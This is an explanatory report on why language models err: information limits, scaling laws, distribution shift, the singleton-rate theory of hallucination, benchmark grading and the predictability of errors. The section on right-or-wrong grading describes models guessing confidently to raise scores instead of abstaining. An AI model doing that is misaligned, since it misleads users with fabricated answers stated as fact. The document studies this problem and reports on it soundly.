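H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before seeing the input X, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose there are 16 equally likely answers, or 4 bits of uncertainty, and the question narrows them down to four, which leaves 2 bits. Then R* is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. R* measures the share of uncertainty that the input removes, not accuracy. Even the best possible guesser here would be right only a quarter of the time.

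The proof uses the principle that processing data can't create information. A model receives only the input, so its output can't contain more information about the right answer than the input does. This holds for models of any size or design. Majumdar divides the missing information into a resolvable part, which someone could supply, and a subjective part, which has no fixed value. If a document identified the right answer among the four in the example, the ceiling would rise to 1. Search tools and worked examples can raise the ceiling in the same way, but they can't supply the subjective part, such as which of two poems is better.

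For arithmetic, formal proofs and programs with complete specifications, R* is 1, so the theorem sets no limit on them. Much of science involves tasks like these, or tasks where more measurements would help, so the theorem does not support a general claim that language models can't be reliable enough for science. It does explain why a model can't learn from more training which of two patients with identical records is ill.

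The theorem applies less clearly to factual questions. Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as information absent from the input. But a model can store a fixed public fact in its parameters during training and then answer without needing that fact in the input. The limit is more relevant to facts that vary from case to case, such as the contents of a company's private files.

Majumdar also shows that the chance of an acceptable output falls exponentially with length if every token carries some minimum risk of an unacceptable error. At a risk of 0.1% per token, an output of 1,000 tokens would be acceptable at most 37% of the time. This assumes that later text can never repair an earlier mistake, but a model that checks its work sometimes repairs its mistakes. He shows that outside checks that correct the text as it is written also slow the decline.

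Majumdar compares top scores on published tests as evidence for different ceilings. Top scores are nearly perfect on mathematics tests where the leading models now score about the same, but on most writing tests they level off well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but graders who disagree about good writing would produce the same pattern. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly.

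### Why task performance can improve faster than loss

A small fall in the average loss can bring a much larger fall in the error rate on a task. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model four times as large, trained with the same computing power but about a quarter of the data. On a collection of Wikipedia text, the figures they report correspond to a loss about 4% lower for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%, so Chinchilla's error rate was almost a fifth lower. The team warned that Chinchilla's larger training set might have included some of the Wikipedia test text, in which case the true fall in loss was even smaller.

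Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. A user who relied on Gopher in one of those four subjects could have seen new errors after switching to Chinchilla.

The scaling laws don't cover reinforcement learning or the use of tools. In reinforcement learning, a program has the model attempt tasks and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This training rewards correct final answers, while L measures how well a model predicts text. Tools such as calculators and search engines change what the model has to work out for itself. Coveney and Succi give GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model, as an example of diminishing returns, because it brought no substantial gains in mathematics and science. But they say it relied on sheer size, unlike OpenAI's o3, which was trained through reinforcement learning to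 reason. The example is therefore evidence against relying on size alone, but doesn't show that the other methods have the same limits. They leave reasoning models out of their analysis, though they doubt that systems built from language models will escape the problem.

In 2025 and 2026, the best scores on some hard tests rose from a few per cent to near the maximum, though some errors remained. A rise from 5% to 95% would cut the error rate by a factor of 19. If error rates on tasks fell with an exponent of 0.1, that cut would have taken about 6 trillion times the resources, which no developer had. The exponents for text prediction are therefore a poor guide to how fast performance on tasks can improve. These gains are weaker evidence about how systems will do on open research questions, because such tests have known answers and reinforcement learning works best when a program can check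 the result.

### Distribution shift

The scaling law and the d/n result both describe performance on data from the same source as the training data. A lower test error may be of little use under distribution shift.

Suppose a company trains a spam filter only on office email, where it misfiles 1% of messages. In use, a fifth of the messages are hospital appointment letters, and it misfiles 40% of those. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40%, or 8.8%. If the company then collects enough extra office email to cut the error on office email to 0.1%, the overall error rate only falls to about 8.1%, unless the extra email also helps with appointment letters. Adding a few hundred appointment letters to the training data might help far more.

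More varied training data can help even when nobody knows in advance which inputs will matter. For example, the image classifier that first trained on 300 million other images did better on pixelated photographs, although part of that gain may have come from its size. But varied data prepares a model for a new situation only if some of the data resembles that situation. A language model whose training text ends in one year can't learn the next year's events by repeating older text or training on more of it.

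Scientists often want predictions for cases unlike those they have already studied, so distribution shift is hard for them to avoid. Coveney and Succi point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, tends to do well on proteins whose sequences closely resemble those in its training data. They also warn that a model trained on a physical system at one scale may fail at another. In turbulent flow, for example, how common extreme movements are depends on the scale. Training also tends to produce smooth functions, so a model may smooth over a sudden jump in behaviour caused by a small change in conditions. More measurements away from the jump would not reveal it, so researchers would need data from near the jump or would have to build the relevant physical laws into the model.

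## Why do language models state falsehoods after training on true text?

Some of a language model's falsehoods come from misconceptions and outdated claims in its training text. Cleaning the text would not remove the rest. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained only on true statements would still produce false ones, and they derive a minimum error rate for one kind of fact. The four researchers, three of whom were at OpenAI when they wrote the first version, revised the argument and added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*.

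"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with a question about co-author Adam Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was told to give the date only if it knew it. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Developers train language models in two stages. The first, *pretraining*, produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token. In the second, *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, and try to reduce its false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations originate in pretraining and persist largely because of how developers grade models afterwards.

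### Turning a language model into a classifier

A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither does one that recites random passages from true training text. But both are poor at the aim of pretraining, which is to predict new text. The proof therefore has to show that a model that predicts well will make errors.

Kalai and colleagues do this by comparing the task of producing true statements with the task of recognising them. They take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The number of statements in each group is |V| and |E|. A language model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can turn it into a classifier by accepting statements with a probability above 1/|E| and rejecting the others. The test for this classifier is half true statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and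 half false statements, drawn evenly from E. The result is:

model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The model's error rate is the probability that a statement it generates is false. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the share of real text they make up.

The proof has separate cases for false statements that the classifier accepts and true statements that it rejects. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted false statement adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

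Now suppose the rejected true statements make up a share r of real text, and therefore r/2 of the test. The model must give a total probability of at least r − δ to statements below the threshold. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model therefore gives the remainder, at least r − |V|/|E| − δ, to false statements. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

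A small example shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. Suppose every statement gives the birthday of one of 100 people, who come up equally often, and the training text gave the birthdays of 80 of them. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. A sensible model gives each known birthday a probability of 1% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 365 dates for each of the other 20 people. Each of those statements gets a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the classifier accepts the 80 known birthdays and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are the 20 true birthdays it rejects, which make up 10% of the test. The bound is twice that 10%, minus |V|/|E|, which is about 0.3%, and δ, which is zero, so at least 19.7% of the model's statements must be false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because a random date is right once in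 365 tries.

### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

The model in this example could avoid every error by moving the spare 20% of probability to the 80 birthdays it knows. Those birthdays would then have 100% of the model's probability but make up only 80% of real text, so δ would be 20 percentage points and the bound would no longer require any errors. However, the model would predict worse, because it would give the other 20 birthdays a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite whenever one of them appeared in new text.

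Pretraining works against any such gap, not only extreme ones. Suppose someone multiplies the probabilities of all accepted statements by a factor s, then rescales everything to add up to 1. If the accepted statements make up a share a of real text and have a share b of the model's probability, the average loss changes by:

−a ln s + ln(1 + b(s − 1))

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is b − a, which has absolute value δ. Unless δ is zero, raising or lowering s slightly would reduce the loss. Training should therefore leave δ small in any model flexible enough to make this adjustment.

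This is a much weaker condition than full calibration because it concerns a single threshold. A useless model that gave every statement the same probability would meet it perfectly. Some evidence also suggests that base models are calibrated in practice. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. But *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which proved an earlier version of the result, points out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the kind its theorem needs, so the plots support the theory only indirectly.

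### Facts that appear only once

The bound is useful only if we can estimate the classifier's error rate. The classifier rarely errs on spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn from examples. But there is no pattern for learning a birthday that never appeared in the training text. Kalai and colleagues treat these missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, which makes no difference to a model that never saw them. On average, the classifier does no better on them than a coin toss. Doubling its error rate of one half gives 1, so the model's minimum error rate is roughly the share of birthday mentions in new text whose answers were missing from the training text.

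Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing estimated their share as the fraction of observations in a sample that occur exactly once. If one observation is removed at random, it is new to the remaining observations only if it occurred once. The fraction of such observations is therefore the chance that the next observation would be new to a sample of almost the same size.

For training data, this fraction is the *singleton rate*. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, with 800 mentions spread over 40 famous people and the other 200 over 200 people who appear once each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, although those 200 people make up 83% of everyone mentioned. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of new mentions will be of people whose birthdays are not in the collection. A calibrated base model will therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.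 Country capitals appear many times each, so their singleton rate is near zero and the theory gives no reason to expect errors about them.

The exact theorem has some correction terms. For N training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so the guaranteed minimum is about 19% before subtracting δ. With a million examples, that minimum falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated learner that memorises every fact it sees, and spreads its guesses evenly over the others, has an error rate close to the singleton rate, so missing facts alone don't force a higher rate.

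That learner gets all the once-mentioned birthdays right. The theorem uses them only to estimate how many other facts are missing, so they need not be the facts that a model gets wrong. A real network may also fail to memorise a birthday after a single mention, which would add errors. Users will see fewer errors than the theorem predicts for text in general if they ask mostly about famous people, and more if they ask about obscure people.

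Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. The theorem still holds when "I don't know" counts as a valid answer. A base model can learn how often writers admit ignorance about a subject, but the text doesn't show which facts are missing from the model's own training data.

Some assumptions make the theorem's figure too low for real models. For example, the theorem assumes that the training text has no errors and that each fact can be worded in only one way. It also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to all others, which makes the figure too high for facts that can be guessed from other facts. A person's name and place of birth are clues to their first language, so a model can do better on first languages than the theorem allows for birthdays.

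Kalai and Vempala explain why more training text may not reduce the fraction of facts that are singletons. Collections of text gain new people, meetings and events as they grow, and in many power-law distributions a constant fraction of the items appears exactly once at every size. Developers also remove duplicate documents on purpose. The missing facts are a case of estimation error that shrinks very slowly, if at all, as data grow.

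### Testing the theory on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They used film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, on 10,000 examples each. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

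A rate of 50% is well below the singleton rate of 100%, but it doesn't contradict the bound, because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality term by term. They found that the strength of the relationship varied between models and data, so the result confirms its direction more than its size. Bigram models also look back only one item, so they can make the primitive error of joining the first half of one true fact to the second half of another.

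The tests on neural networks were closer to practice. Miao and Kearns wrote 10,000 artificial biographies, each with a name, birth date, employer and four other attributes, and trained four existing models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on them. The models made fewer false statements when fewer biographies appeared only once in the training data. These models were small, old and already pretrained, and nobody has yet confirmed the relationship for a large model trained on web text.

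The theory also predicts that deliberate miscalibration can reduce false statements. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training, which made a small T5 model overconfident about them. Its rate of false statements fell by about 40%, and its accuracy in completing facts from a prompt stayed about the same, though ordinary training would have kept improving it. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and they improved by 8 to 10% only when the repetition came at the start. The theory doesn't explain that difference. Repetition may also make a model mention the repeated facts too often.

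Kalai and colleagues say this work largely supports their theory. The initials and employers of the reviewers listed on the paper, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, match those of Kalai and Vempala, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

### False references to well-known works

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. In one case, lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting court cases that did not exist. The singleton argument doesn't explain false references to works that many people cite. Kalai and Vempala note that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its author's web page, on a CV and in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and they see no statistical reason for a model to invent them.

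They suggest that limited capacity is another cause. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters must also store grammar, arithmetic and everything else. Kalai and colleagues similarly suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would, even a database built from the same training text. This is the approximation error described in the previous section.

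Simpler cases show that an unsuitable model can err however much data it has. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but a trigram model makes the same prediction for both because it uses only the words "out of". If both beginnings are equally common, that prediction will be wrong at least half the time. Modern models have had trouble counting letters for a related reason. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word DEEPSEEK as a few tokens instead of separate letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked it ten times how many Ds the word contains, it always answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same developer, spelled the word out and counted one D.

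Capacity is a plausible explanation for false references, but neither version of the theory includes a test of it. False references may also arise when a user asks for an article that supports a very specific claim and no such article exists. The only correct response is then to say so. Looking references up in a database would help in both cases, and Kalai and Vempala recommend it even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text.

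### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The theorem about singletons applies to base models. Post-training can teach a model to *abstain*, or decline to answer when it is unsure. Several methods already reduce false statements substantially, so the remaining question is why developers haven't gone further.

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets four right. The model that guesses scores 64% and the one that abstains scores 60%, even though the guessing produced 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, and nine gave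 no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

The same thing happens with real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the newer GPT-5-mini because it answered almost every question, though it was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate one.

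Their proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). An answer with a probability q of being right then has an expected score of:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. Abstaining scores zero, so it is the better choice below the threshold.

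| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 version mistakenly gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. The journal version uses 3.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams do it. The new part is telling the model the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious model or a bold one scores better, and developers could keep arguing about the right size. If the question states the penalty, a good model can adjust how readily it answers, as students do when they read exam instructions. Outside tests, users rarely say how much a wrong answer would harm them, so a model that follows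 stated penalties well might still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question.

### What abstention costs

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to measure the effect of caution in four leading models from late 2025. In the standard condition, each model answered the question once. In the cautious condition, the model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The percentages below are calculated from the scores they report, so rounding may shift them by about a point.

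| Model | Standard: right / wrong / abstained | Cautious: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

Caution removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but every model also gave fewer right ones. Gemini 3 Pro gave 19 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 10 fewer right ones, so its accuracy, the usual measure, fell. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one, the cautious version scores better. For the other three models, an even smaller penalty is enough. The method also takes more computation, since the model must answer twice and then compare the answers.

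Many SimpleQA questions are obscure, such as what years a particular Mexican politician was vice president, so these error rates are higher than users would see on everyday questions.

Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions even without the extra step. When it was told always to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, abstaining had prevented about 24 wrong answers and 9 right ones per 100 questions.

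Stating the penalty helped, but the models still guessed too often. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 in the standard condition when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would lead a developer to reject a method that prevents most wrong answers. It does not measure how much such scores have contributed to the hallucination rates of current models. Measuring that would require developing otherwise identical models under different grading rules.

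### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued in 2024 that language models can't avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues reply that only base models must hallucinate. As a counterexample, they describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions in its database, does well-formed arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem's bound because the system is badly calibrated by the theorem's definition.

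Abstention also lets a model avoid errors on questions that no system can answer. For example, a model that tries to decode a well-encrypted message without the key will fail, because no known method can do so in a reasonable time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Search tools reduce the number of unanswerable questions, but a model that has learned to guess will still guess when a search finds nothing.

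The reply refutes the claim that every possible language model must hallucinate, but a database with a calculator is far from a system that people would use to write, summarise and explain. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones. A general assistant could avoid all hallucinations only by declining many questions that it would have answered correctly, unless it could identify exactly which of its answers were wrong. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment were far from being able to identify their wrong answers that precisely.

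Kalai and Vempala note that most language models give every possible text a probability above zero, so they can in principle produce any falsehood. But a model could hallucinate so rarely that the dispute would no longer matter to users in practice.

### Measured rates in 2026

The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates for three 2026 models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and developers have since released newer models.

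The hallucination rate is probably the share of questions that a model answered wrongly, instead of abstaining, among those it did not get right. GPT-5.5's rate of 86% can't be a share of all questions, because it answered 57% of them correctly. If the rate is calculated this way, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking, as it does in the SimpleQA results. Of the four models tested, Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest wrong answers in the standard condition, 28 per 100 questions. But it almost never abstained, so it gave wrong answers to more than 90% of the questions it failed to get right. For Claude Opus 4.5, that figure was about half, although it gave slightly more wrong answers overall. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs a third figure, the share of given answers that were wrong, which was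 about 28% for Gemini 3 Pro and 45% for Claude Opus 4.5.

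## Can users foresee which inputs will go wrong?

An error rate shows how often a system is wrong, but not which of its answers a user should check. We usually judge which of a person's answers to check by how hard the task looks and how hesitant the person sounds. With AI systems, difficulty is a useful but incomplete guide, and wrong answers often sound as confident as right ones.

### Why human mistakes are easier to anticipate

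*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) points out that people tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often answer "I don't know" to related questions. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. Organisations build their checks around these patterns. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people who do the same task for too long make mistakes.

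Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' mistakes are spread more evenly across topics than people's are, and that models state them as confidently as correct answers. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. They also see similarities with people, whose answers to opinion polls, for instance, also change with small changes in wording. Their essay contains no measurements, and later data show that errors are not spread as evenly as it suggests.

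People also expect easy questions to be safe because they themselves learn easy skills before hard ones. Almost everyone who can do calculus learned to add first. Training on text has no such order, since it lowers the average loss over all kinds of text at once. So a model can be good at hard problems that are common in its training text but unreliable on easy ones that are rare or have an unusual form.

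### Strange errors

*Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) describes an extreme case called *strange error*. A change to the input that people can't notice or would consider irrelevant leads to an output that looks radically wrong to anyone who knows the right answer.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that fits both parts of the definition. An image classifier recognized a space shuttle in a very grainy picture with 99% confidence. After ordinary JPEG compression, which changed the picture in a way people can hardly see, the classifier labeled it a submarine. Nobody had designed the change to cause an error. On a set of similarly grainy pictures, compression lowered the classifier's accuracy from 57% to 10%.

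Some strange errors come from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. But strange errors can also happen by accident, and an adversarial example may cause only a mild error, such as confusing two similar breeds of dog. Many random errors look normal, such as a birthday that is wrong by a week.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs use strange errors to argue that an error count alone can't show how much to trust a system. They borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man labels pictures of cubes and is nearly always right, but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Anyone who saw this would start to doubt his other labels. Similarly, if a medical AI is right in 990 of 1,000 cases and an oncologist in 950, it doesn't follow that the AI's judgment is better supported when they disagree. Comparing error counts would be enough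 if all errors were equally harmful, but a strange error may do much more damage than an ordinary one.

A model may rank the possible labels for an input quite differently from how people would. People expect it to confuse similar things, such as an elephant and a hippopotamus, but its second choice for a cube could be almost anything. Users can't foresee the error by looking at the input either, because the cause is invisible or seems irrelevant. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that nobody can anticipate the nature and size of strange errors without a better theory of what triggers them.

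One possible rule would allow only models whose outputs never stray too far from the truth. But developers can test only a limited sample of inputs, so they could never be certain that a model met the rule. The rule might also exclude an accurate model in favour of one that makes more errors of a familiar kind.

The argument has limits. Strange errors need a large set of possible outputs, so Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a test for the presence or absence of one disease can produce them. Their main real example is ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that researchers picked because they cause radical errors. The collection therefore shows that such errors occur without tampering, but not how common they are.

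### Errors on easy questions in older language models

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) measured how well human expectations of difficulty match the errors of language models. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about science and about the location and size of cities, and transformed information, for example by reformatting text or changing a schedule.

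For most tasks, Zhou and colleagues used a measurable feature as a stand-in for difficulty, such as the number of carries in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. For science, they used existing human ratings. Mostly non-expert participants in an online survey estimated how likely people were to fail sample questions. The team kept the features that best matched these expectations and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" into "quoting" scored about 50.

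Each model received every question in 15 natural wordings, at temperature zero. A program classified the roughly 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and replies that did not answer the question.

Correct answers became rarer as the questions got harder, and the correlation was high in nearly every case. Human expectations therefore predicted errors to some extent. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which users could count on a correct answer. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and it was almost perfect on the easier ones only in science.

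Even when errors correlate strongly with difficulty, easy questions can still go wrong. Suppose a model gets 2% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones wrong, and a user asks it 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The model will make about 18 errors on the easy questions and 10 on the hard ones. A user who correctly judges the hard questions to be riskier and checks only those answers will miss almost two thirds of the errors.

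Users also could not rely on the models to avoid questions they would get wrong. Newer models trained to follow instructions avoided far fewer questions than the early ones, often giving plausible wrong answers instead, and the models did not reliably avoid more questions as difficulty rose. In a second survey, participants who judged whether the models' outputs were correct often accepted wrong ones. The models' errors and the participants' oversights were both rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

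Zhou and colleagues suggest two causes, neither of which they tested. Developers may have added enough difficult material to the training data to outweigh the simple examples, and later training usually penalised answers that hedged or looked uncertain.

The study left out reasoning models and models that use tools, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. A follow-up document by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues lists dozens of similar failures in newer systems, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. These anecdotes show that the problem continued, but not how often it occurred.

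### Errors on easy questions in reasoning models

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that reasoning models still failed consistently on some tasks that people find easy. The researchers changed well-known logic and mathematics puzzles to make the answers trivial. The models did very well on the originals but tended to fail on the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. A user who knows this can be careful with questions that resemble famous puzzles, and for that user these errors are systematic.

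Other trick questions are harder to spot. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions with a hidden catch, such as a missing requirement. The title question is an example, since walking there leaves the car at home. The correlation between how natural a question sounded and how often models answered it wrongly was only −0.059, so users can't rely on odd wording to reveal these questions. Weaker models tended to fail on the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with those of the other models, so experience with one model may not carry over to another.

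Both sets of questions were designed to make models fail, and neither shows how often models get ordinary easy questions wrong. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) instead uses 339 mathematics problems written for people, taken from South Korea's university entrance exam. The dataset gives the percentage of examinees who got each problem wrong. These percentages come from hundreds of thousands of examinees, so they measure how hard people found each problem, rather than how hard it was expected to be.

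Without extended reasoning, most models solved fewer than 10% of the problems. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 scored 93.2% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore made about two errors in 339 problems.

For each model, Park and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the model's error rate on a problem to the examinees' error rate. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rates rise by equal amounts. When reasoning, the leading models had slopes below 0.4, and their lines started below zero. GPT-5.1's line started at −9.4 percentage points, so with a slope below 0.4 it would not rise above zero until more than 23% of examinees got a problem wrong. GPT-5.1's remaining errors therefore tended to fall on harder problems, as users would expect.

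How hard people found a problem was still a weak guide to whether the models would solve it. The examinees' error rate explained only 18% of the variation in the models' average accuracy across problems with reasoning, compared with 27% without it. Reasoning also made some correct answers wrong. Among 204 problems that fewer than 60% of examinees failed, one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered 11 correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. Two other models did the same on seven and four problems. But reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-32B's overall score from 6.5% to 61.7%, so it corrected far more answers than it spoiled.

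Park and colleagues also report a summary measure of how much reasoning helps on hard problems compared with easy ones, relative to the examinees. It differs widely between models with similar scores, including −4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +24 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because it measures the benefit of reasoning, it doesn't directly show where the remaining errors lie.

None of the 339 problems was trivial. Difficulty figures were available only for problems worth three or four points, and the "easy" group includes problems that up to half of examinees failed. The study therefore shows that strong models do well on moderately hard exam mathematics, but it can't show whether they are reliable on much simpler questions.

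Several studies of other tasks find that people and models struggle with the same items:

- *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems about finding the likeliest explanation. When at least three quarters of the models failed a problem, people were right 48.7% of the time. When at least three quarters of the models were right, people were right 84.6% of the time.
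- *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday questions about cause and effect. Both groups made similar errors, and small changes in wording often caused both to fail.
- *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on computer code that someone had deliberately made hard to read. The accuracy of reasoning models had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.47 with human accuracy across tasks, while for other models the correlation was close to zero.

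How well human difficulty predicts errors also depends on the type of input. In *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025), models that handle both text and images were less accurate on text problems that people found harder. On visual puzzles, their accuracy was roughly the same at every difficulty level or varied irregularly, so the models were not much more likely to solve a puzzle that looked easy to a person.

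This agreement may weaken as models improve. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that as models reasoned for longer, the length of their reasoning matched how hard humans find a problem more closely than it matched the models' own chance of failing. Short reasoning is therefore not a reliable sign that an answer is correct.

A statistical predictor may do better than users' intuition. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates the demands of each question on 18 scales, then uses the ratings to predict whether a given model will succeed. The paper reports high predictive power for individual questions, including questions from new tasks.

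### Why a rare error can still be close by

Random errors also matter for security, because an attacker can look for them. Ford and colleagues show how the error rate on noisy copies of an image is related to the distance between the original image and the nearest error. They add Gaussian noise, which changes each colour value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values.

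Suppose the classifier is right about the original image, and a flat boundary at distance d separates right outputs from wrong ones. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A noisy copy crosses the boundary when this part is larger than d, which happens with probability Φ(−d/σ). Here Φ(t) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is below t. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, then μ = Φ(−d/σ), and solving for d gives:

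d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

| Share of noisy copies the classifier gets wrong | Distance from the original to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3σ |
| 1% | 2.3σ |
| 0.1% | 3.1σ |
| One in a million | 4.8σ |
| One in a billion | 6.0σ |

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a typical noisy copy is about √150,528 × σ, or 388σ, from the original. With an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is therefore more than 160 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. Random noise rarely reaches it because the noise is spread over so many directions that hardly any of it lies in the direction of the boundary.

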